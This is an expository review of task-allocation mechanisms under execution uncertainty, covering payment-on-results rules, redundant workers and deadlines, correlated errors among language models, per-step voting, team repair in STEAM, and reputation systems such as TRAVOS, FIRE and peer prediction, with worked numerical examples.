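Neither version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues proves their claim. Both say only that it follows from the earlier theorems, because substituting one multilinear function into another gives a multilinear function. Multilinearity would matter if the centre replaced the worker's own opinion with 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, then recalculated the pooled estimate and paid accordingly. If the pooled estimate were a plain average, agent 1 would receive 0.9 for success and 0.4 for failure, before any subtraction. If it expected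 to succeed with probability 0.6, its own opinion, its expected payment would be 0.7, which matches the pooled estimate. If the pooled estimate were instead the highest opinion, agent 1 would receive 1 for success and 0.8 for failure. Its expected payment would be 0.92, although the pooled estimate is 0.8.

But in their model the true probability is the pooled figure, not agent 1's own opinion. With plain averaging, which they allow, agent 1 would then succeed with probability 0.7 and expect 0.75, so this payment rule would still give the wrong incentive.

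Calculating the other workers' part of the payment from reports does not help either. If agent 1's honest rating of agent 2 were 0.9, agent 1 could raise its own payment by reporting 1. It would gain 0.1 if the centre used the highest opinion and 0.05 if the centre used the average.

A centre that pays on actual results can therefore choose its pooling rule for accuracy. Taking the highest rating is usually inaccurate, because a single overgenerous rating can inflate the estimate. If agents realise this, they stop believing the pooled estimate and again have a reason to distort their own ratings to correct it.

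### When agents are willing to take part

Honest agents may still lose by joining if they dislike what the others do. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Bob, Tom and Alice, who are going to the same party. Without a ride, Alice would spend 20 on a taxi. Picking her up would cost Bob 3 or Tom 2. Bob would like to drive Alice, and worries that if she goes with Tom, she will discuss with Tom the business ideas she and Bob have.

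Suppose Alice's company is worth 2 to Bob and 3 to Tom, and Bob would lose 3 if the other two travelled together. All three are certain to attend. The total value is 20 − 3 + 2 = 19 if Bob drives Alice and 20 − 2 + 3 − 3 = 18 if Tom does, so Bob should drive. But without Bob, Tom and Alice could have had 21 between them instead of 20, so Bob pays 1. He also loses 1 on the drive, even after counting Alice's company, and ends up with −2.

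Zhao and colleagues prove that honest agents never expect to lose by taking part if, and only if, nobody without a task is harmed by what the others complete. Bob's fear of Tom and Alice travelling together breaks this condition. When the centre pools opinions, the guarantee also requires it to use the worst-case rule described earlier to set what it subtracts from each payment.

However, the proof compares the payoff from joining with zero, and Bob might not get zero by staying out. If he stayed out and Tom drove Alice, Bob would lose 3, so he would be 1 better off joining. The condition matters most when an agent can prevent an arrangement, or escape its effects, by refusing to join.

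### Workers who dislike risk

The guarantee also covers only average profits. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, it needs a new definition if agents are not risk neutral.

In some mechanisms, insurance can keep agents honest even if they dislike risk. In *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, Dughmi and Peres (2012) study mechanisms that are truthful for risk-neutral agents but make some decisions at random. The centre can guarantee each agent its average payoff by making up the difference when the agent is unlucky and collecting it when the agent is lucky. They prove that honesty is then a dominant strategy for agents who dislike risk, even if the centre doesn't know how strongly they dislike it. The assignments and average payments stay the same.

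This works because the centre knows the odds, but when the risk is that a worker fails, the worker may be the only one who knows them. In the film example, insuring the winner would mean paying it the same whether or not it delivered the images, as in the ordinary auction. Worker 1 could then profit again by overstating its reliability. The centre therefore has to leave workers with some of the risk, because that risk makes overstating reliability expensive.

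Later work has extended payment on results in other directions but still assumes risk neutrality. In *Task Allocation on Networks with Execution Uncertainty*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2022) let results vary in quality instead of only succeeding or failing. A worker might have a 30% chance of good work, a 20% chance of poor work and a 50% chance of failure. Their mechanism pays for the quality that the requester verifies and rewards workers for inviting others who might do the job better. But it still compares workers by expected quality minus cost, so if two workers have equal costs, it treats one who always delivers quality worth 5 the same as one who delivers quality worth 10 half the time and nothing otherwise.

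*Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization* describes some mechanisms for electricity networks that have a different goal. They pay customers to reduce their demand and aim to meet a collective target with a set probability, without recruiting too many people or spending too much. If the required probability is 95%, a plan with a 94% chance of meeting the target falls short, however good its average result.

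## Duplicate workers, reassignment and team repair

Payment rules and pooled opinions help a requester choose the best worker, but even that worker may fail. A group can reduce the damage from a failure by giving the same task to several workers, passing a failed task to someone else, or letting a teammate take over a lost member's role.

### What a second worker adds

Suppose a task is worth 100, and each worker costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.7. One success is enough, the workers fail independently, and the requester can tell a good result from a bad one.

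| Arrangement | Chance of success | Expected cost | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0.7 | 10 | 60 |
| Two at once | 0.91 | 20 | 71 |
| Three at once | 0.973 | 30 | 67.3 |
| Second worker only if the first fails | 0.91 | 13 | 78 |

The second worker matters only in the 30% of cases in which the first fails. It succeeds in 70% of those, which adds 21 to the expected value for a cost of 10. A third would add only 6.3, less than its cost. Hiring the second worker only if the first fails gives the same chance of success as hiring both at once, but the requester pays for the second only 30% of the time. If there is time for a third attempt after two failures, the expected net value rises to 83.4.

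The calculation changes if the requester can't recognise a good result. If two workers disagree, it has no basis for choosing between them. If it hires three and accepts the majority answer, the answer is right with probability 0.784, and the expected net value is 48.4, less than with one worker. Hiring three is better than hiring one only if each worker costs less than 4.2.

The benefit of duplication also depends on the workers failing on different occasions. If two workers always fail together, the second adds nothing. Hiring both at once then nets 50, and hiring the second only after the first fails nets 57, so the requester should hire only one. Otherwise, hiring both at once is worthwhile if the second worker fails in fewer than two thirds of the cases in which the first fails. Hiring the second only after the first fails is worthwhile if that figure is below nine tenths.

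### Buying backups against a deadline

A deadline limits how long a requester can wait before hiring a backup. In *Algorithms and mechanisms for procuring services with uncertain durations using redundancy*, Stein, Gerding and colleagues (2011) describe a designer who has an hour to render an image worth $100. An office computer costs $0.60 and takes two hours on average, but its time varies enough that it meets the deadline 39% of the time. An outside mainframe costs $60 and takes 90 seconds on average.

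The office computer alone nets $38.75 and the mainframe alone nets $40. The best plan starts three office computers at once and calls the mainframe after 54.5 minutes if none of them has finished. This nets $82.27, because the designer almost always meets the deadline and needs the mainframe only about 26% of the time.

These figures assume that the delays come from other users' jobs, so each computer's delay is independent. If the delay depends instead on how hard the image is to render, all three office computers take equally long and the designer needs only one. The best plan is then to call the mainframe after 52 minutes, which nets $60.02. A hard image slows the mainframe too, but it is still usually fast enough to meet the deadline. A backup can therefore be useful even when its delays are perfectly correlated with the first worker's, if it is much faster.

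In simulations, Stein and colleagues' redundant plans were up to 130% better than methods without redundancy. The best hiring order can depend on the deadline. In one example with a deadline of 1.5 time units, the requester should start with a cheap, slow provider and add a fast, expensive one halfway through. If the deadline is 1 time unit, it should start with the fast provider and keep the slow one as the backup.

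Self-interested providers may exaggerate their speed to win work. Stein and colleagues extend payment on results by making each payment depend on when the first provider finishes. Honest reporting is then an ex-post equilibrium, and honest providers don't expect to lose by taking part. In this version the centre must find the best plan, which is impractical with hundreds of providers. An approximate version keeps both properties and typically loses less than 10% of the value.

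### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Software engineers tried duplication long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, hoping the programs will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, 24 of the programs failed at least once, and they failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been statistically independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such shared failures to programmers reading ambiguous specifications the same way and choosing similar designs.

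Language models often share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A requester who hires only the most accurate models may therefore get less variety in their errors.

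These percentages measure whether models give the *same* wrong answer, not how often they fail together. Both matter for a vote, because workers that fail together can win a majority if they give the same wrong answer but split the vote if their answers differ. If the requester can check results, only the chance that every worker fails matters.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a requester who could recognise the right answer would have gained a lot by asking all of them.

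*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

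Chen also proves that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three of the workers in the earlier example each fail 30% of the time and each pair fails together 9% of the time, as if they were independent. All three could fail together anywhere from 0% to 9% of the time. At 9%, the third worker never succeeds when the first two have both failed, so paying for it does not lower the group's failure rate.

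Choosing models for their differences can make majority votes wrong less often. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared majority votes by 200 diverse groups with votes by other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. On the tenth, a very difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer right ones. They left more questions unanswered, which is useful if the requester can send those questions to a better worker.

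Forecasting errors can also coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging these models' forecasts therefore removes much less error than averaging the same number of people's.

### Voting on every step

In a long job, it matters whether workers duplicate the whole job or each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of completing the sequence, so duplicating entire attempts would not help.

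Meyerson and colleagues instead asked the model for one move at a time. Each call gave the model the current position and the general strategy for the puzzle, and the model returned a move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer had *k* more votes than any other, then went on to the next move.

To see why this works, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same alternative. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. Therefore:

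chance that the right answer wins a step = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing s steps without an error is this figure raised to the power s. To complete them all with probability t, the system needs a lead of at least

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle, with a 95% target for the whole solution.

| Error rate of a single vote | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
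|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a lead of 3, and it completed the puzzle without an error. The formula supports their choice of 3 for any error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36%. At an error rate of 0.1%, a lead of 2 would give a 35% chance of success, while a lead of 3 gives 99.9%. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the job, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of steps.

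The formula assumes that votes are independent and that every step is equally hard, but a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest, and one took 18 rounds to decide. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, which were more likely to be wrong. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

If a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes an error more likely. With p = 0.4 and a required lead of 3 votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but on a few, models were wrong more than half the time and repeated votes settled on the same wrong move.

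Their remedy has the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its first votes disagree, because a bad move may cause a visible problem later. It also counts votes from plans that began at the previous position. The longest puzzle OpenAI's o4-mini could solve rose from 143 moves to 195. But if all the first votes agree on a wrong move, the system accepts it without further checks. Different moves were hard for different models, so asking another model might help when asking the same one again does not.

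The researchers supplied the strategy in both puzzles, so the experiments test only whether models can carry out a given plan reliably. Voting on every step also requires someone to divide the job into steps small enough that answers can be compared.

### Giving a failed task to someone else

A centre that doesn't want to pay for duplicate workers can instead reassign a task after it fails. When some tasks can't start until others finish, reassignment also protects later workers from a false claim by an earlier one.

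Ghoneim and Rintanen (2011), in *Reassignment-Based Strategy-Proof Mechanism for Interdependent Task Allocation*, study workers who fail only because they claimed an ability they don't have, so each worker's probability of success at a task is either 0 or 1. Ghoneim and Rintanen prove that no efficient mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy if the centre assigns tasks only once.

In their example, a company improves a piece of land in stages, each of which adds 10 to its price. The project has seven stages, but neither contractor can do the sixth, so they can complete at most five.

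| Stage | Contractor 1's cost | Contractor 2's true cost | Contractor 2's claimed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Cannot do it | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | Cannot do it | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

If contractor 1 is honest, stage 3 goes to contractor 2, who fails, and the last two stages never start. Contractor 1 could save the project by claiming that stage 3 would cost it only 4, so another worker's lie gives it a reason to lie, as in the relay examples.

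With reassignment, stage 3 passes to the worker who reported the next lowest cost, here contractor 1, and the project continues. It stops early only if nobody else claims to be able to do the failed task. A worker who caused any failure receives nothing, even for the tasks it completed. Each of the others receives:

(value of the tasks it completed) + (net value of the tasks the others completed) − (best net value the others could have provided on all the completed tasks)

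The last term comes from the others' reports, ignoring any claim that has already led to a failure. In the example, contractor 1 completes stages 1, 3 and 5 and receives 30 + 11 − 18 = 23. After costs of 13, its profit is 10. Contractor 2 completes stages 2 and 4 at a cost of 9 and receives nothing. It would have made a profit of 4 by reporting honestly, and the company would have kept 9.

Ghoneim and Rintanen conclude that this mechanism is efficient, that honest workers never lose by joining, that the centre makes a profit and that honesty is a dominant strategy. Their own example contradicts the last claim. Suppose contractor 1 says that stage 1 would cost it 6. The stage then goes to contractor 2, who fails, and then to contractor 1. The company now ignores contractor 2's claim about stage 1, so the amount it subtracts falls from 18 to 13 and contractor 1's profit rises from 10 to 15.

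The proof assumes that a worker's reported cost can't change the amount subtracted, but it can, because it affects which of the other workers' claims the centre tests. Continuing to count failed claims would not solve the problem. Contractor 1 would then lose 1 by rescuing stage 3, because it provides a net value of 4 there and contractor 2 had claimed 5.

Honesty is still an ex-post equilibrium, because honest rivals make no false claims to expose. Nothing fails in this model when everyone is honest, so reassignment is useful only after someone has lied. The model also assumes a failed attempt costs nothing and causes no delay. Ghoneim and Rintanen leave accidental failures to future work, because the centre would then need to know whether to replace a worker or let it try again.

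To provide its guarantees, the mechanism also rules out some worthwhile projects, because it assigns a task only if that task is worth at least its own cost. The company would not pay 12 to clear a site if clearing added only 10 to the price, even if doing so made several profitable stages possible.

The centre's profit is no longer certain if workers have limited capacity. Suppose only worker 1 can start either of two projects, at costs of 4 and 2, and only worker 2 can finish them, at costs of 1 and 7. Each worker has time for only one task. Each task is worth 10, so the first project has a net value of 15 and the second 11.

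Because neither worker can be replaced, each receives the full 10 for its task. Worker 1 makes a profit of 6 on the first project and 8 on the second, so it gains by hiding its ability to start the first. To prevent this, the centre has to pay it more than 10, so it spends more than 20 in total on a project worth 20.

### Teams that repair themselves

Members of a team with a shared goal have no reason to make false claims, but they may not know that a teammate has failed. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes this problem among simulated helicopter pilots in military training exercises. The programmers had written a separate coordination plan for each situation they expected. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander finished fighting and flew home without the others.

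Tambe's solution, a program called STEAM, draws on the theory of joint intentions. Cohen and Levesque (1991) explain the idea in *Teamwork* by comparing ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules but have no common goal, whereas those in a convoy have decided to travel together, so each has to care whether the group succeeds. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) had earlier formally defined such a commitment in *On Acting Together*.

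In Tambe's summary, a team is jointly committed to a goal if its members all know that they all want to reach it and have not yet done so. Each member must also keep pursuing the goal until the whole team knows that it has been reached, has become impossible or no longer matters. A member who discovers one of these things privately may stop pursuing the goal, but must then make sure that the others know. Under this rule, the commander would have had to tell the company that the fight was over before leaving.

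STEAM also gives the pilots rules for working out whether one member's failure ends a joint task:

- **All roles needed.** Scouting ahead while the company waits requires both scouts and a company to wait for them.
- **Any role enough.** An attack can continue as long as one helicopter can still fight.
- **One role depends on another.** Any helicopter can keep flying towards the destination, but when they fly in formation, each depends on the leader. If the leader crashes, the whole team has to respond.

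Programmers can combine these rules, for example to describe a task that needs one particular member and either of two others. The rules correspond to the AND and OR structures of earlier sections, but STEAM uses them to decide when to repair the team, not whom to hire at the start.

When the team loses a role it cannot do without, STEAM looks for a replacement in four steps:

1. Each member works out who has the abilities the role requires, excluding whoever caused the failure.
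2. It rules out anyone whose current role is also essential.
3. A remaining candidate takes the role and tells the team. A subteam's leader can also volunteer the whole subteam.
4. The replacement gives up any old duties that conflict with the new role.

In one of the earlier failures, the orders assigned no one to scout. With STEAM, another subteam noticed the gap and took over. If no replacement exists, as when the only possible scout has crashed, the team agrees that the mission has failed and flies home. When choosing a replacement, STEAM checks whether a candidate is able and available but does not estimate its probability of success.

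Keeping everyone informed can take a lot of messages. STEAM therefore sends one only if

(chance that teammates don't already know) × (cost of their acting without the information) > (cost of the message)

In clear weather, a pilot does not announce that the company has reached a point on its route, because the others can see it and missing it would do little harm. The pilot does report an enemy tank, even if the others have probably seen it, because missing the tank could be disastrous. The programmers supplied STEAM with the costs as rough levels, such as low, medium and high, instead of exact numbers.

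Tambe compared three versions of a four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions, which differed in visibility, the penalty for sending messages and other factors. A balanced team used the rule, a cautious team always communicated, and a reckless team sent only the messages whose absence would do the most harm. The balanced and cautious teams completed the attack mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed, at first because it got stuck on the way to the battle.

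With more than six helicopters, the cautious team sent so many messages that the simulation could no longer run in real time. The balanced team sometimes sent more messages than it needed to. In a separate transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, fewer than the balanced team. But when the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, only the balanced team performed properly.

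STEAM also avoided all nine failures that Tambe lists from the earlier exercises, although he had designed it with those failures in mind. Its teams took part in about ten larger exercises, in which human pilots set the missions and judged the results favourably. These results show that the rules worked in practice, but they do not show that the rules were optimal. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out that joint intentions theory does not claim to produce optimal teamwork.

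## Estimating reliability from track records and witnesses

Unlike STEAM's repairs, payment rules and backup plans depend on reliability estimates, which a requester usually has to build from workers' track records.

### From a record to an estimate

The obvious estimate is the share of past tasks that succeeded. By that measure, however, a worker that has succeeded at its only task is certain to succeed again, and ranks above one that has succeeded 99 times in 100. The Beta method, named after the probability distribution it uses, avoids this problem. The requester starts by treating every probability of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r successes and s failures, its estimate is

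(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

One way to estimate a worker's reliability is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record, then divide the successes by the total number of tasks. Eight successes in ten tasks give 9/12, or 0.75, and a worker with no record gets 0.5.

The formula comes from averaging all possible values of p, the worker's probability of success, with each value weighted by the probability that it would produce the observed record. For a given sequence of r successes and s failures, that weight is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. After a single success, the weight is p and the weighted average is 2/3.

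A longer record changes the estimate only a little but makes it much more certain.

| Record | Estimate | Chance that the true figure is within 0.1 of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 success in 1 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 4 in 5 | 0.71 | 43% |
| 8 in 10 | 0.75 | 58% |
| 80 in 100 | 0.79 | 99% |

With long records, halving the typical error takes about four times as many results.

A risk-neutral requester filling a single job needs only the reliability estimate, because an estimate of 0.75 gives the job the same expected value however certain the estimate is. Certainty matters when the requester is deciding whether to gather more evidence, or when one worker has to succeed at several tasks. An untried worker has an estimated chance of 0.5 on each of two similar tasks, but its chance of succeeding at both is 1/3 instead of 1/4, because success at the first is evidence that it will succeed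 at the second.

### Discounting witnesses who were wrong before

A requester that knows little about a worker can ask witnesses, which are agents that have already dealt with that worker. In *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), the requester does this only if its confidence, shown in the last column above, is below a chosen minimum. Each witness reports how many successes and failures it has seen. If the witnesses are honest and the worker treats everyone alike, the requester can add up the counts as though it had seen all the results itself. In an example from *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005), pooling three agents' records raises confidence from 0.4 to 0.8.

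Simply adding witnesses' reports to the record lets a liar distort the estimate greatly, because a witness can invent as long a record as it likes. Teacy and colleagues start with a record of about 800 results that gives an estimate of 0.66. A report of 200 successes and 200 failures lowers the estimate to 0.61, and a report of 5,000 of each lowers it to 0.51.

TRAVOS therefore judges each witness by the outcomes of jobs that followed its earlier reports. Suppose a witness reports 70 successes and 30 failures, which gives an estimate of about 0.7. The requester looks up the past jobs it gave to workers after this witness had estimated their success rate at between 0.6 and 0.8. It applies the Beta method to the results of those jobs to calculate the probability that the true success rate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. That probability is the witness's accuracy score, a.

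The requester then moves the report towards a state of knowing nothing:

adjusted estimate = 0.5 + a × (reported estimate − 0.5)

It adjusts the report's uncertainty in the same way and converts the result back into successes and failures. The table shows these steps for the report of 70 successes and 30 failures.

| Results after the witness's earlier reports of 0.6 to 0.8 | Accuracy score | What the new report counts for |
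|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.2 | 0.8 successes, 0.5 failures |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.54 | 4.3 successes, 2.4 failures |
| 70 successes in 100 | 0.97 | 52 successes, 23 failures |
| 2 successes in 10 | 0.006 | Almost nothing |

This method is very cautious. Even after ten results that support a witness, its 100 reported results count as only about seven. But it also keeps a stranger from doing much harm, since even 10,000 invented results count as fewer than two.

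TRAVOS can also undervalue honest witnesses. If all the workers a witness describes succeed about 80% of the time, which is the boundary between two of the ranges TRAVOS uses, the witness's score stays near 0.5 however many accurate reports it gives. TRAVOS also ignores a witness that always reports the opposite of the truth, although a requester could learn a lot by reversing its reports.

Teacy and colleagues tested the system in a simulated market with 20 witnesses and 101 workers, whose true probabilities of success ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Some witnesses were honest, some made random errors, and some lied, reporting an estimate of 0.9 as 0.1. The requester had to estimate every worker's reliability from the witnesses' reports alone. Always guessing 0.5 would have given an average error of about 0.25.

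The researchers compared TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System, which assumes that most witnesses are honest and ignores reports far from the average. They averaged the results over 50 runs for each mix of witnesses.

- **Half the witnesses lied.** Both systems did better than guessing 0.5. TRAVOS became more accurate as the requester gained experience of the witnesses, while its rival did not improve.
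- **All the witnesses lied.** Both systems did worse than guessing 0.5, though TRAVOS was less badly misled.
- **All the witnesses made random errors.** The rival was slightly more accurate when the requester had fewer than ten earlier dealings with each witness.

Bad witnesses can also mislead a requester that has its own experience. When half the witnesses lied and the requester had dealt with each only ten times, its estimates were for a while less accurate if it combined their reports with its own experience than if it used its experience alone. The problem disappeared once it had dealt with each witness 20 times.

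### Combining several sources

TRAVOS assumes that a worker's reliability never changes. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, a system that drops this assumption. Requesters rate each job from −1 to 1, and FIRE estimates reliability as a weighted average in which each rating loses half its weight every five rounds. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) similarly reduces the weight of older evidence when recording the reliability of language models.

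FIRE draws on four sources, with these weights in the tests:

| Source | Weight |
|---|---|
| The requester's own experience | 2 |
| Rules about roles, such as expecting honesty from an agent with the same owner | 2 |
| Witnesses, whom the requester finds through its acquaintances | 1 |
| References that the worker has collected from past customers | 0.5 |

References have the lowest weight because workers show only their best ones. The requester multiplies each source's weight by a reliability figure, which rises with the amount of recent evidence and falls when ratings disagree. One recent rating has a reliability of 0.5, and three identical ones have 0.875. If a requester has given a worker one recent rating of 0.2 and the worker presents three recent references of 0.8, the requester's rating gets a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the references together get 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.44. The combined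 rating is 0.38, which is closer to the requester's rating than to the references.

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE with 100 simulated workers, of whom 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Each job gave the requester a gain between −10 and 10. One group of 500 requesters used FIRE, and another used SPORAS, which collects everyone's ratings centrally and gives each worker a single score.

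| Interaction | Average gain with SPORAS | Average gain with FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| 5th | 3.53 | 5.06 |
| 10th | 3.62 | 5.53 |

FIRE did better with far fewer ratings, averaging 3.3 per estimate after ten rounds, compared with 15.6 for SPORAS. In the simulation, workers gave poorer service to distant requesters, so one requester's rating could mislead another. FIRE reduced this problem by giving more weight to a requester's own experience.

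References made a large difference early on. In a separate comparison, requesters who used them gained 5.89 on average at their tenth interaction, while those with only witnesses and their own experience gained 2.57. But Huynh and colleagues assumed that everybody was honest, so the test does not measure the damage a worker could do by asking its friends for false references.

### Is trust just a probability?

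Both systems use the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust. As Wagner and Arkin (2011) quote it, trust is "a particular level of subjective probability" that another agent will perform an action, assessed before the action can be monitored.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that treating trust as a subjective probability leaves out most of what matters. In their account, trust consists of beliefs about another agent, including its competence and willingness to do the job. These beliefs are used to estimate the risk and decide whether to depend on that agent. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from his son's school. The father would ask his son about the boy's character, education and morals, rather than the probability of an assault, and form his expectation from the answers.

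The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of commercial risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word would be redundant if it meant only a subjective probability, but deny that this is all it means. Steve Marsh, who once looked for a way to represent trust in computers and considered using probability, also came to doubt that it is a probabilistic notion, as he recounts in eCampusOntario's *Can We See It?*

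The dispute makes no difference to a risk-neutral requester choosing between workers on fixed terms, because only their costs and chances of success affect its average gain. It matters when the requester can change the terms. Suppose two workers each succeed 70% of the time at a task worth 100. One lacks the skill for the harder cases, and the other sometimes neglects the work for better-paid jobs. A bonus of 10 for success might raise the second worker's success rate to 90% without changing the first's. The requester's expected value after paying the bonus would rise from 70 to 81 with the second worker but fall to 63 with the first. A backup or an easier task would be a better remedy for the first worker's lack of skill.

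The requester has seen the workers only without the bonus, so to predict what they would do with it, the requester needs a belief about why they failed. This is true even if, as a defender of Gambetta's definition could argue, the requester needs only two probabilities for each worker, one with the bonus and one without.

Members of a team with a shared goal have less reason to doubt one another's willingness, but Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that such teams still involve trust, because each member depends on the others to succeed. They add that people differ in how much risk they accept, so two requesters with the same estimate of a worker's reliability may decide differently about relying on that worker.

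### Workers who never get a chance

A requester that always hires the worker with the highest estimated reliability may never discover a better one. If its usual worker has an estimate of 0.75, an untried worker with an estimate of 0.5 never gets a job, so the untried worker's estimate never changes.

The same thing can happen to a good worker after one unlucky failure. A worker that succeeds 90% of the time has a one in ten chance of failing its first task. If it does, its estimate drops to 1/3, and the requester does not hire it again. Overestimates tend to get corrected, because an overrated worker keeps getting jobs until its failures lower its rating.

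Trying a new worker can therefore be worth a short-term loss. Suppose each task is worth 100, the usual worker succeeds three times in four, and a newcomer with the same cost is equally likely to always succeed or always fail. Trying the newcomer once loses the requester 25 on average, but half the time the requester finds a worker that is worth 25 more on every later task. The trial produces a net gain on average if more than two tasks follow.

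In Huynh and colleagues' simulation, requesters made this choice at random, with odds that changed over time. They compared the gain they expected from the best worker they knew with the average gain they had received from all workers so far. The chance of trying an unknown worker was

1 / (1 + e^((best − average) / T))

where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. If the best known worker should yield 5 and the average is 1, a requester tries someone new 27% of the time when T is 4, but only 2% of the time when T is 1. Requesters therefore experiment a lot at first and later rely mostly on what they have learned.

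When requesters share their results, each would rather let another requester risk trying a newcomer. Starting newcomers on a low rating makes this worse. SPORAS gives every new agent the lowest possible reputation, so that bad workers cannot escape their records by rejoining under another name. Huynh and colleagues note that this may discourage newcomers from taking part. References partly solve the problem, because a newcomer that persuades one requester to hire it can show the result to the next.

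### Too many requests for the same worker

If requesters share information, they may all choose the same worker and overload it. Han Yu, Chunyan Miao and colleagues have studied this problem among agents that can handle only a limited number of requests at a time.

Suppose 100 requesters each need one task done today. The best worker succeeds at 95% of the tasks it attempts, four others succeed at 80%, and each of the five has time for 20 tasks. If everybody goes to the best worker, it completes 19 tasks on average and the other 81 requesters get nothing. If the requesters divide the tasks evenly among the five workers, they can expect 83 successes.

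The crowding also distorts the record. A requester that counted every unfinished task as a failure would estimate the best worker's reliability at 0.2, based on 19 successes and 81 failures. Requesters might then all switch to another worker and overload that one instead. But the first worker is as reliable as before, because its probability of success covers only tasks it is able to attempt. The 80 tasks it had no time to start are evidence about its workload, so a useful record would list them separately.

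A centre can prevent overload by accounting for each worker's capacity when it assigns tasks. Without a centre, requesters can spread their requests by choosing at random among several good workers. Overload can occur even when all the agents are honest and share a goal. FIRE's tests could not reveal overload because the simulated workers could serve many requesters at once.

### Paying witnesses for honest reports

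TRAVOS limits the damage from lying witnesses but gives witnesses no direct reward for honesty. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which Ramchurn and colleagues describe as rewarding each witness for how well its report fits others' experience.

Paying witnesses whenever their reports match would not always encourage honest reports. Suppose half of all workers succeed 90% of the time and the rest 60% of the time, and two witnesses have each hired the same worker once. If the first witness saw a success, the probability that the second did too is 0.78. If the first saw a failure, the probability that the second saw a success is still 0.66. A witness that saw a failure would therefore be more likely to match the other's honest report by reporting a success.

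Peer prediction instead treats the first witness's report as a forecast of the second's. A report of success becomes a forecast of 0.78 that the second witness will report success, and a report of failure becomes a forecast of 0.66. The centre then pays for accuracy, for example with the quadratic scoring rule:

payment = 1,000 × (1 − (result − forecast)²)

The result is 1 if the second witness reports success and 0 if it reports failure. If the second witness is honest, a witness that saw a failure can expect 775.6 for saying so and 761.2 for claiming a success. A witness that saw a success also loses 14.4 on average by lying.

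The gain from honesty is small compared with the payment, and a competitor might lose more than 14.4 by helping a rival's reputation. The centre could raise all the payments, but it still could not turn reports into forecasts without knowing how common good and bad workers are.

A more serious problem is that honesty is only one of several equilibria. If both witnesses always report success, whatever they saw, each receives 951.6, whereas honest witnesses would receive about 815 on average. Neither gains by being the only one to tell the truth, so both have a good reason to keep lying.

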